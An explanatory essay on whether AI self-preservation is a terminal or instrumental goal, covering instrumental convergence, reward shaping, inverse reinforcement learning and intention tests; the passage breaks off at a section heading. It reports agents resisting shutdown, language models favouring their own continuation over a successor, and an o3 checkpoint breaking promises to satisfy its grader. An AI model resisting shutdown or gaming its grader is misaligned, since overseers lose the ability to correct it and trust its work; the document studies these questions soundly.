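# Whether self-preservation in trained neural networks can be called terminal or instrumental

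## Means, ends and the claim that survival can pass from one to the other

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, self-preservation means behaviour that makes an agent's own continued operation more likely. An agent is any system that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model with access to tools. Avoiding shutdown is the usual example of self-preservation. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a tendency to resist shutdown or modification even when this conflicts with the agent's assigned objective. The paper uses "self" to mean only the agent's operational identity in a given context, with no implication of consciousness.

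Self-preservation is instrumental if it serves some other goal and terminal if it is pursued for its own sake. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, might disable its own off-switch before leaving for either reason. If it does so only because it can't bring the coffee while switched off, its designers can remove that reason, for instance by having a second robot ready to finish the errand. If its goal is survival itself, it would disable the switch even with no errand to run, and having a second robot ready would make no difference.

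A common worry is that training could turn instrumental self-preservation into terminal self-preservation. This conversion claim depends on the assumption that a trained neural network separates its goals into means and ends.

Some cases of shutdown avoidance may be neither terminal nor instrumental self-preservation. In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that autonomous agents had resisted shutdown. Migliarini and colleagues cite an objection from Rajamanoharan and Nanda that the agents might simply have received conflicting instructions. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Palisade's researchers suggested that training on mathematics and coding tasks, which rewards mainly the correct final answer, may teach a model to work around obstacles, including shutdown.

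### Two distinctions that are easy to run together

A terminal goal, or end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake, even when it serves no other goal. An instrumental goal, or means, is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and drops when it no longer helps. The same goal can be both, as when people want to be healthy. Most want health for its own sake and also because illness would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

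Writers on AI often use "final" or "intrinsic" where others use "terminal", but "intrinsic" can cause confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists both "in itself" and "for its own sake" as traditional glosses on intrinsic value. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, holds that these phrases belong to different distinctions. The first is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from some other source. The second is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means.

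Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives cases in which the way someone values a thing doesn't match the value the thing has. Money has only instrumental value, yet the miser values it for its own sake. A child may love a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although the bear has no value at all. For the coffee robot, only the way of valuing matters. Someone who claims that a network has survival as a terminal goal is not claiming anything about whether its survival is worth anything.

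Langton also corrects Korsgaard by pointing out that valuing something "for the sake of something else" is broader than valuing it as a means. A man may value his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He then values it for the sake of something else, but not as a means, because he does not value it for its effects. The argument about AI needs the narrower sense, in which an agent pursues survival for what survival brings about.

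### Why almost any goal makes survival useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took special care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals, including survival, improve the odds of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

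1. An agent has a goal that extends some way into the future.
2. The agent is more likely to reach the goal if it is still running, because it can then act towards it.
3. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to do most for its goal.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, under a wide range of goals and conditions.

Survival appears nowhere in the goal itself. A little arithmetic makes this plain. Let the coffee robot score an outcome 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and add a bonus *s* if the robot is still running at the end. Disabling the switch raises the probability of coffee from *q* to *p*, raises the probability of still running from *t* to *r*, and costs the robot *c* in time and effort. It does better to disable the switch when

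(*p* − *q*) + *s*(*r* − *t*) > *c*.

If a robot has no terminal interest in survival, *s* = 0 and the condition becomes *p* − *q* > *c*. If an undisturbed robot succeeds 95 times in 100, and there is a one in ten chance that someone presses the switch on the way, then *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.855. The robot will therefore disable the switch whenever *c* is below 0.095, roughly a tenth of the value of a coffee, even though survival itself adds nothing to its score.

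Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", which *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests a felt, human kind of urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns, though doing so serves most people's goals. On his account, agents with human-like motivation often seem to place some final value on their own survival. Designers could build an artificial agent that places no final value on it, but under fairly wide conditions that agent would still care about survival instrumentally. He thinks this instrumental interest is limited too, since a program that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy and more reason to make sure that whatever runs in future has the same goals.

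The argument describes an agent that already has goals and reasons from them. Omohundro makes this explicit in the transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), where he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He adds that it makes no difference to him whether the system is made of neural nets or theorem provers. Bostrom takes intelligence to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

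Omohundro gives a reason to expect advanced systems to fit the description. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without improving its position by its own standards. Rivals can exploit such flaws. A system able to examine and rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove them, and in the limit it would behave like an agent that maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average score of its possible outcomes. This argument concerns systems that redesign themselves, so it does not automatically apply to a network that came out of ordinary training and has never inspected its own structure. People nevertheless widely apply it to AI of every kind, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes the convergence thesis as foundational to current discussion of AI alignment,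 the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

### What a trained policy is

A policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into what it does. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes that function. The network receives the observation as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of arithmetic and outputs a probability for each action the agent can take. The arithmetic depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training consists of changing them.

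In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour during training, gives it a number. A learning algorithm then shifts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable in similar situations. In one common family of methods, the shift after action *a* on observation *o* is proportional to

*A* · ∇ log π(*a* | *o*).

Here π(*a* | *o*) is the probability the network gave the action, and ∇ (the gradient) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The advantage, *A*, is the reward that followed minus the reward expected in that situation. If the action turned out better than expected, *A* is positive and the action becomes more probable, and if it turned out worse, the action becomes less probable.

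Many of these methods get the expected reward from a critic, which is a second network or a second output of the same one. The critic learns a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation. For the coffee robot, the estimate would be high beside the coffee machine and low in a corridor where someone is reaching for the switch. Developers normally don't need the critic after training. Some methods don't use a critic. In others, of which Q-learning is the best known, the network estimates the future reward for each action and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so the estimate is still used after training.

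The reward function is normally not part of the trained policy, which is one reason not to equate the reward with whatever goal the network may have. Developers usually freeze the weights after training. A frozen network can still respond to recent events if it keeps some record of them, but its weights won't change until someone trains it again.

A trained policy can do surprising things that it was not specifically rewarded for. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained agents to play hide and seek in an environment with movable objects. The hiders received reward only for evading the seekers, and they learned to build shelters out of the objects. Hendrycks and colleagues call this tool use an instrumental goal, which is a natural description because the shelters helped the hiders hide. But the behaviour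 alone doesn't show whether anything inside the network represents a shelter as a means to hiding.

Language-model agents are trained differently. Developers first train the network to continue text, most of it written by people, and then adjust it with human feedback and reinforcement learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that such a model may imitate human goals and ways of thinking from the first stage, and lists ordinary human self-preservation instincts among the traits that would be dangerous in a highly capable agent. A chess program always has the same task, whereas the developer or user of a language-model agent writes the task into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it responds. The same frozen weights can therefore serve opposing goals at different times.

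A prompt can determine which system a model treats as itself. Migliarini and colleagues gave each of 23 language models the same comparison between two AI systems twice, telling the model once that it was the system already in use and facing replacement, and once that it was the proposed successor. They counted how often the model recommended keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second. Over 1,000 scenarios, this rate exceeded 40 per cent for more than half of the models, and ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. Because the prompt assigned the model's identity, the figures may reflect loyalty to an assigned role as much as any interest in survival.

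### How a means becomes an end in people

The idea that a means can turn into an end is much older than AI. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people seem to want other things for their own sake. His example is money, which is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and is worth only what it will buy. But people come to associate money with what it buys, and in time they want it for its own sake. The wish to possess money often becomes stronger than the wish to spend it, and can keep growing even as the desires it was meant to satisfy fade. Mill thought that people could come to want power, fame and virtue in the same way, and he approved of this in the case of virtue.

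Mill described the outcome as money becoming part of a person's happiness. G. E. Moore objected, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill had "broken down the distinction between means and ends" on which Mill's own theory depended. If whatever serves an end can count as part of it, there is no longer a clear fact about whether the miser has acquired a new end. The claim that a means has become an end makes sense only if the two stay distinct throughout the change. Mill also saw that people continue out of habit what they first did from some motive, which is different from wanting to do it for its own sake.

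In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport named this process the functional autonomy of motives. He argued that an adult's motives may grow out of earlier ones and afterwards run independently of them. One of his examples is a former sailor who first came to love the sea while earning a living on it. The man is now a wealthy banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he longs for the sea as much as ever, or more. Allport was concerned with the motive's present independence from its origin, and how the sailor came to love the sea does not explain what sustains his longing now.

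Hendrycks and colleagues apply the idea to AI and call it intrinsification. They suggest that for people, getting money usually coincides with getting something enjoyable, and the brain associates the two until money alone triggers the reward signal. A network trained by reinforcement learning likewise learns to repeat behaviour that brings reward. If some condition often accompanies success, the network might begin to seek that condition even if it didn't originally aim for it. They call their discussion of drifting goals speculative, and the example they develop is power. Survival seems to fit at least as well, since an agent that is off can't take further actions to earn reward.

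They write that goals can drift in this way if agents continue to adapt to their environments, rather than being essentially fixed after the training phase. They expect future systems to keep adapting. If a policy's weights are frozen, any conversion of this kind would have to happen during initial or later training.

### The conversion claim in four premises

In the notation of the coffee robot example, conversion means that *s*, the weight on survival itself, starts at zero and becomes positive. But a trained network may not contain anything that corresponds to *s*, so the claim must be stated without assuming the formula. It depends on four premises.

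1. The network's goals are ordered into means and ends: it pursues some things for their own sake and others because they help to bring those about.
2. Survival is at first among the means.
3. Training moves survival among the ends.
4. The move makes a difference that someone could detect, in what the network does or in how it works inside.

Premise 1 is what the network would have to share with the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Premises 2 and 3 concern the same network at different times, so evidence for them has to come from more than one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training). Premise 4 makes the claim more than a change of label. If the network behaved and computed the same way under either description, investigators would have nothing to find and designers nothing to guard against.

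A network could also have survival as an end without converting it from a means. A language model might learn this attitude directly from human writing, or, as Bengio and colleagues warn, an operator might deploy a self-preserving system on purpose. In either case, premise 2 would be false, but self-preservation could still be terminal.

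## Why the training reward does not say what a network's ends are

Reinforcement learning seems to offer a simple way to tell ends from means. The reward function scores some events directly, while the value function is also high in situations that bring no reward themselves but make later reward likely. The relation between the two is

*V*(*s*) = expected value of [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of situation *s*, *r* is the reward for the next step, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. One could define a terminal goal as whatever earns *r*, and an instrumental goal as whatever only raises *V*. Suppose the coffee robot's developers give it a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for anything else. By this definition, delivering coffee is a terminal goal, while standing beside the coffee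 machine and staying switched on are instrumental goals.

Defining a network's ends as whatever its training rewarded describes the training set-up accurately, but it can be wrong about the policy that training produces. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. By this definition, the coin was the agent's end and running right was only a means.

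The definition would also settle whether a means can become an end before anyone examined a network. No means could become an end unless the developers changed the reward function, however much the policy changed. If they added a bonus for staying on, survival would become an end immediately, before training had changed any weights.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

The definition could still be right in practice if training reliably produced agents that pursue reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that it generally does not. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A coffee robot of this kind would choose to raise its score without delivering coffee over delivering coffee with the scoring turned off.

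Turner's main argument is based on what reward does during training, where it enters the update rule *A* · ∇ log π(*a* | *o*) only through the advantage, *A*. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the updates mostly strengthen its responses to them. If the robot later finds out about the button, training will never have reinforced any attempt to get it pressed.

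Turner rejects the argument that training should select for agents that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Turner thinks the same reasoning would support too many other conclusions. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting agents that reach the goal also selects agents that reach red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it. Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge on the reward-maximising policy, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

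In 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Gwern's view is most plausible for programs that search ahead while they run, as some chess and Go programs do. Such a program contains the rule that scores a win and uses it to choose moves, so defining its ends by the reward works fairly well. That definition fits a frozen policy network much less well. Another forum post, *Two notions of a goal*, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its learning. Only the first notion applies once training stops, while both apply to an agent that keeps learning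 as it acts.

Language models weaken one of Turner's arguments. He had reasoned that a network early in training has no thoughts about reward, so the updates cannot strengthen them. But a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this, and said that evidence would have to settle the question.

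Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. The conflict between grader and leadership matters because, without it, a model might adopt the grader's preference on the assumption that its developers share it.

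Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to break an explicit promise to finish. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if they said it rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also sided with the grader more strongly on neutral matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. There was little or no such trend when the conflict was between authorities other than the grader.

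This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes earns reward, at least on coding tasks. It does not directly test Turner's claim, because the model that breaks its promise still completes the task. It also does not support defining a network's ends by its training reward. Developers were training the model with reward at both checkpoints, but the two checkpoints responded very differently to beliefs about the grader, so the presence of a reward function doesn't show how strongly a model pursues reward.

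Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure does not separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. A model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself, or to avoid modification and so protect some other objective. In the second case, reward would be a means to a form of self-preservation, whereas the tempting definition makes self-preservation a means to reward.

### A penalty for shutdown that changes no choice

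Even if a policy did maximise its training reward perfectly, the reward function would not settle what its ends are, because different reward functions can favour exactly the same choices. One way to construct them is potential-based shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit to Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999). A developer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every situation, with zero for any situation in which the run is over. The developer then adds to the reward for each step

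γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Ng and his co-authors proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. For the coffee robot, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 while the robot is on and 0 when it is off.

1. A step after which the robot is still on adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.
2. The step on which the robot shuts down adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10.
3. Nothing is added after shutdown.

This looks like a severe penalty for shutdown, ten times the charge for an ordinary step. But suppose the robot stays on for *n* steps and shuts down on the next. The discounted total is

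−(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) − 10 × 0.9ⁿ = −10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) − 10 × 0.9ⁿ = −10.

The total is the same for every *n*. If the robot never shuts down, the penalties of 1 per step also add up to 10. A plain bonus of 1 for each step the robot stays on has a quite different effect.

| When the robot shuts down | Total with −1 per step alive and −10 at shutdown | Total with +1 per step alive |
|---|---|---|
| On the first step | −10 | 0 |
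| After 1 step alive | −1 − 9 = −10 | 1 |
| After 2 steps alive | −1.9 − 8.1 = −10 | 1.9 |
| After 10 steps alive | −6.51 − 3.49 = −10 | 6.51 |
| Never | −10 | 10 |

The penalty doesn't change which behavior earns the most reward, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, at the same discount. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting situation, so the robot loses 10 for being on at the start, whatever it does afterwards. The plain bonus doesn't cancel, so every delay of shutdown earns the robot more reward. In the notation of the earlier inequality, the weight on survival, *s*, stays at zero under the shaped penalty but becomes positive under the plain bonus.

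Developers could reward one robot only for coffee and add the shaped penalty to another robot's reward. If the training reward defined a network's ends, survival would be a means for the first robot and an end for the second. But the same policies are optimal for both, and the two robots could finish training with identical weights. The definition would then classify survival differently in two identical networks.

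The effect of the penalty also depends on the discount γ. If γ is 0.5, the robot loses a total of 2 in reward by staying on forever and 10 by shutting down immediately, so it does better to stay on. If γ is 0.99, it loses 100 by staying on forever and still loses 10 by shutting down, so it does better to shut down at once.

The proof concerns optimal policies, which real training often doesn't reach. Developers use shaping because more frequent reward can speed up learning, so training with it may produce a different network than training without it. Evidence that the two networks have different ends would still have to come from the networks, since the reward functions alone don't establish that.

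### What behaviour reveals about reward

An investigator could try to infer from the finished policy's behaviour which reward it acts as if it were maximising, rather than asking which reward the developers used. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. If the method gave a unique answer, whatever appeared in the inferred reward could count as the network's ends.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward. One, representational unidentifiability, comes from the way people write rewards down. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, changes no behaviour in any environment. A constant reward is also consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. No experiment can remove this ambiguity,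 but most of it is harmless. A bonus of 1 in every state, including "off", would be such a constant, so the plain survival bonus changes choices only because the robot stops receiving it at shutdown.

Experimental unidentifiability is more serious, and Amin and Singh illustrate it with an example in which a means is hard to tell from an end. An agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*, and some of these paths pass through square *y*. Perhaps only *x* carries reward and *y* is merely on the way, or perhaps *y* carries a smaller reward of its own. The agent's behaviour in that maze fits both explanations. When the experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, the agent goes to *y*, which shows that *y* is rewarding in itself.

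Amin and Singh ran simulations on a grid of 100 squares with rewards between 0 and 10. Even for the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. They also proved that an experimenter who could freely rearrange the environment would need only a small number of experiments to recover the reward as precisely as desired, apart from the choice of units. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that its rewards depend only on which state it reaches.

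Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole step, including the action and the next state, which leaves more ambiguity. One agent they consider takes better actions more often, with probabilities that depend in a fixed way on how much better those actions are. Even an observer who knew the exact probability of every action could not tell whether the agent's reward included a shaping term such as the shutdown penalty. Moving the walls would not help, because shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing agents with the same reward but different discounts can narrow the possibilities.

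We also can't tell from an agent's behaviour how its reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose that whatever the coffee robot does in a certain corridor during training, someone switches it off there one time in ten. One reward function gives 0 whether or not the robot is switched off. Another gives 1 if it stays on and −9 if it is switched off, which also averages 0 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9). Both favour the same behaviour in training.

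Suppose the robot now carries a cover that makes the switch impossible to press. Under the first reward function, using the cover in the corridor is worth only what it adds to the chance of delivering coffee. The second function adds 1 for survival itself. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the new environment changes the probabilities of what follows an action, the agent's behaviour in the old environment places no limit on the average reward it might assign to that action.

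All of this assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward competently. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a further result, that no one can uniquely divide a policy into a planning algorithm and a reward function. For example, an agent that always takes the best action under one reward function behaves exactly like an agent that always takes the worst action under the same function with its signs reversed. According to the same result, preferring the simpler explanation does not reliably identify the true one. Behaviour alone may therefore not establish even the first premise of the conversion claim, that a trained network orders its goals into means and ends.

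Knowing an agent's goal would not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes an agent that maximises a known utility and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. Its example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Doctors then start giving patients a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the system has done so far, but the better treatment under the new conditions depends on which model is used. An observer can't tell which one the system uses, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

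Bellot and colleagues give the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out at least one decision after a known change. If the system knows that something has changed but not how, the observer can rule out nothing. If the system has internalised a proxy for the utility its developers measure, the observer can still make some predictions when the relation between the two is known to within some limit. If that relation is unknown, past behaviour doesn't constrain what the system might prefer in a new environment. A first real opportunity to prevent shutdown may well be a change of this kind, so a clean record in training is little evidence of how an agent would respond to it. Observing the system in several environments does tighten the predictions.

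### When rewarding a means does change the outcome

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that the distinction between means and ends matters even though many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The paper applies the distinction between reward and value to a person's goals instead of a network's. The true reward *r* expresses what the person wants for its own sake, and the optimal value function *V*\* measures how well each state serves those wants. The agent receives a proxy reward that mixes the two.

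Their example has three states.

1. The common state gives reward 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step, and otherwise remains.
2. The instrumental state gives reward −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
3. The terminal state gives a large reward *M*, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The person wants the agent to maximize its average reward per step. The best policy is to always move, which earns an average of ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. With ε = 0.01 and *M* = 20, this is about 0.19.

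Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of 1 instead of −1. This is *M*/20, only one-twentieth of the reward it gives the end. By the proxy, an agent that keeps moving earns about 0.21 per step, because it spends nearly all its time trying to leave the common state, while an agent that stays in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. Maximising the proxy therefore means staying in the instrumental state permanently, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can produce.

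Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation, β, by treating the proxy as the sum of (1 − β)*r* and β*V*\*, apart from scale and a constant. In the numerical example, the instrumental state has almost as high a value as the terminal state, because an agent that has reached it is one step from the large reward. A β of about 0.07 is enough to make staying the better policy. They prove that for any fixed positive β, however small, the same failure occurs once *M* is large enough and ε small enough.

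This can happen only if the agent can't often revisit the state with high reward but can visit, as often as it likes, another state with high value and a true reward well below average. If ε were 0.1 instead of 0.01, an agent that kept moving would earn 1.75 per step under the proxy, more than the 1 it would get for staying, so the same mistake in the reward would do no harm.

This also explains why potential-based shaping is safe when a plain reward for a means is not. With shaping, the agent gains reward when it moves to a more valuable state and loses that reward when it leaves, so going round in a loop gives the agent no net reward. The faulty proxy rewards the agent again for every step it spends in the valuable state.

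Proxies of this kind can arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and care about health. In a common method, a person compares short clips of behaviour and an algorithm fits a reward function to the choices. The method treats each choice as a judgement of only what happens within the clips, but people also consider how promising the situation is at the end. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and the clips compare single steps, the learned reward matches the value function up to a constant, given unlimited data. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

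Something similar happened in a study by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in which an agent trained on a learned reward for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there. Marklund and colleagues caution that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for realistic cases like this one, although the resemblance is clear.

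They also apply the idea to shutdown. Suppose a person's terminal goal is for the agent to shut down. A conflated proxy would give some reward for steps towards shutdown, which are only a means to that goal. The agent might do best by repeating those steps without ever finishing, so that it stays on to collect more reward. The reward function can therefore make it rewarding for an agent to pursue a person's means for their own sake, without any change in how a network orders its goals. The case is hypothetical, and it depends on the agent being able to repeat the steps for reward. If each step could earn reward only once, the agent would gain nothing more by staying on.

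## Defining the difference by what happens when the goal changes

In Amin and Singh's maze, an experimenter can move the walls and discover that square *y* is rewarding in itself. Experimenters can try the same approach on survival with a goal-change test, in which they change, remove or fulfil an agent's goal and then observe whether the agent still pursues the supposed means. Having a second robot ready to finish the coffee errand would be such a test.

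Claims about current systems already depend on whether survival is a means or an end. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* says that recent agents resist shutdown because they pursue goals and have tools and situational awareness, not because they have a survival instinct. Testing this explanation would require a situation in which an agent pursuing a goal would behave differently from one that values survival itself.

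Watching an agent resist is often not enough to tell whether its self-preservation is terminal or instrumental. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, compares an agent that maximises its expected time alive with one that maximises reward and stays on because that helps. He argues that an observer can't reliably tell them apart by monitoring their behaviour from outside. He proposes looking for a statistical signature in an encoding of their recorded trajectories. His evidence comes mainly from small simulated grid worlds, though, and the method wrongly flagged 40 per cent of one group of control agents. His argument against monitoring is convincing if the observer leaves the environment alone, but weaker if an experimenter can change what resisting achieves.

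### When an agent intends an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use changes of this kind to define intention. Suppose an agent's action causes some outcome. The agent intended that outcome if a different action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

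The definition excludes side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

An agent's survival can be a side effect too. Suppose the coffee robot takes the stairs because they are quicker, and so misses a person who is waiting by the lift to switch it off. If that person went home, the robot would still take the stairs. This is self-preservation in the broad sense, but the robot's survival is neither its goal nor a means to its goal.

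Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, assigns numbers to a case from English law. The analysis uses an earlier definition of intent by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which Ward and colleagues also build on. A plane owner can go shopping, which is worth 1, or plant a bomb on the plane and collect insurance worth 100. The explosion would kill everyone on board, which counts for a negative amount *k*, so planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*. If the plane were going to explode anyway, the owner would go shopping and still collect the insurance, for a total of 101 + *k*. The owner therefore intends the explosion. If only the deaths were going to happen anyway, shopping would be worth 1 + *k*, and the owner would still plant the bomb. The owner therefore foresees the deaths but doesn't directly intend them. English law can still treat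 them as murder, because it also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person knows are virtually certain.

### The definition in a causal model

Ward and colleagues make the idea precise with a structural causal influence model. The model consists of a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for every variable except the agent's decision. Some variables are utilities, and the agent chooses a policy to maximise their expected sum. The coffee robot's decision whether to resist affects whether the robot stays on, which affects whether the coffee arrives, which affects the robot's utility.

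Let π be the policy the robot follows and π̂ an alternative. The robot intends the outcomes in a set *Y* if

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* held as it would be under π],

and no smaller set would do. Here E is the expected value and *U* the total utility. The left side is what the robot expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in *Y* still turned out as they do under π.

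The definition uses a set of outcomes because agents can act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, though none of these alone would persuade her. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list. The definition excludes this outcome by requiring the smallest possible set, since guaranteeing her a place on the list would add nothing to her reasons.

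The full version also holds outcomes fixed only in the circumstances where the agent's choice affected them. Suppose a recommender system shows addictive videos to increase viewing time. It intends the viewing time that the videos cause, but not the extra time when a user falls asleep with the app open.

This version of the definition depends on the agent's causal beliefs and values. Nobody can simply read either off a trained network, so Ward and colleagues add a version that uses only behaviour. They treat the agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes a situation, including any change an experimenter has made, and returns the policy the agent would follow. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if its policy changes when the experimenter guarantees that outcome. As before, the experimenter must look for the smallest set of outcomes that produces the change.

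They prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions.

1. The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that whatever the experimenter changes, the agent follows a policy that maximises its expected utility in the changed situation.
2. The agent chooses its original policy over the alternative only if the original brings strictly more utility.

Suppose the coffee robot stops resisting when the experimenter guarantees its survival. If it had not been resisting in order to survive, resisting would still be strictly better for it, and an optimal robot would not have stopped. Conversely, suppose the robot does resist in order to survive. Once its survival is guaranteed, complying is at least as good as resisting. An optimal robot switches if complying is better, but if the two are equally good, only assumption 2 ensures that it switches.

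These are demanding assumptions for a trained network. Robust optimality requires the network to act optimally under every change an experimenter could make, including changes that put it in situations far from anything in its training. A network that resists out of habit could violate either assumption. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet these assumptions.

### Trying the definition on GPT-4

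Ward and colleagues judge that the coin agent did not intend to get the coin. They also try the behavioural definition on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They argue that GPT-4 is close enough to a policy oracle to be worth testing, because it adapts to changes in its prompt across a wide range of tasks.

In one case, a user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to try treating themselves. When the user wrote the same message but added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

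In another case, the prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that it was a great choice. If the question mentioned an apple instead, GPT-4 still hinted at a banana. The apple question serves as a control, showing that mentioning a fruit other than a banana did not stop the hints.

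A third prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, which included getting the user to say "monkey" first, and hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana".

The paper gives only one exchange for each variation, and the researchers had to judge whether two replies differed in meaning. The cases illustrate the method well, but they are weak evidence about how GPT-4 behaves in general.

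### Means and ends both count as intended

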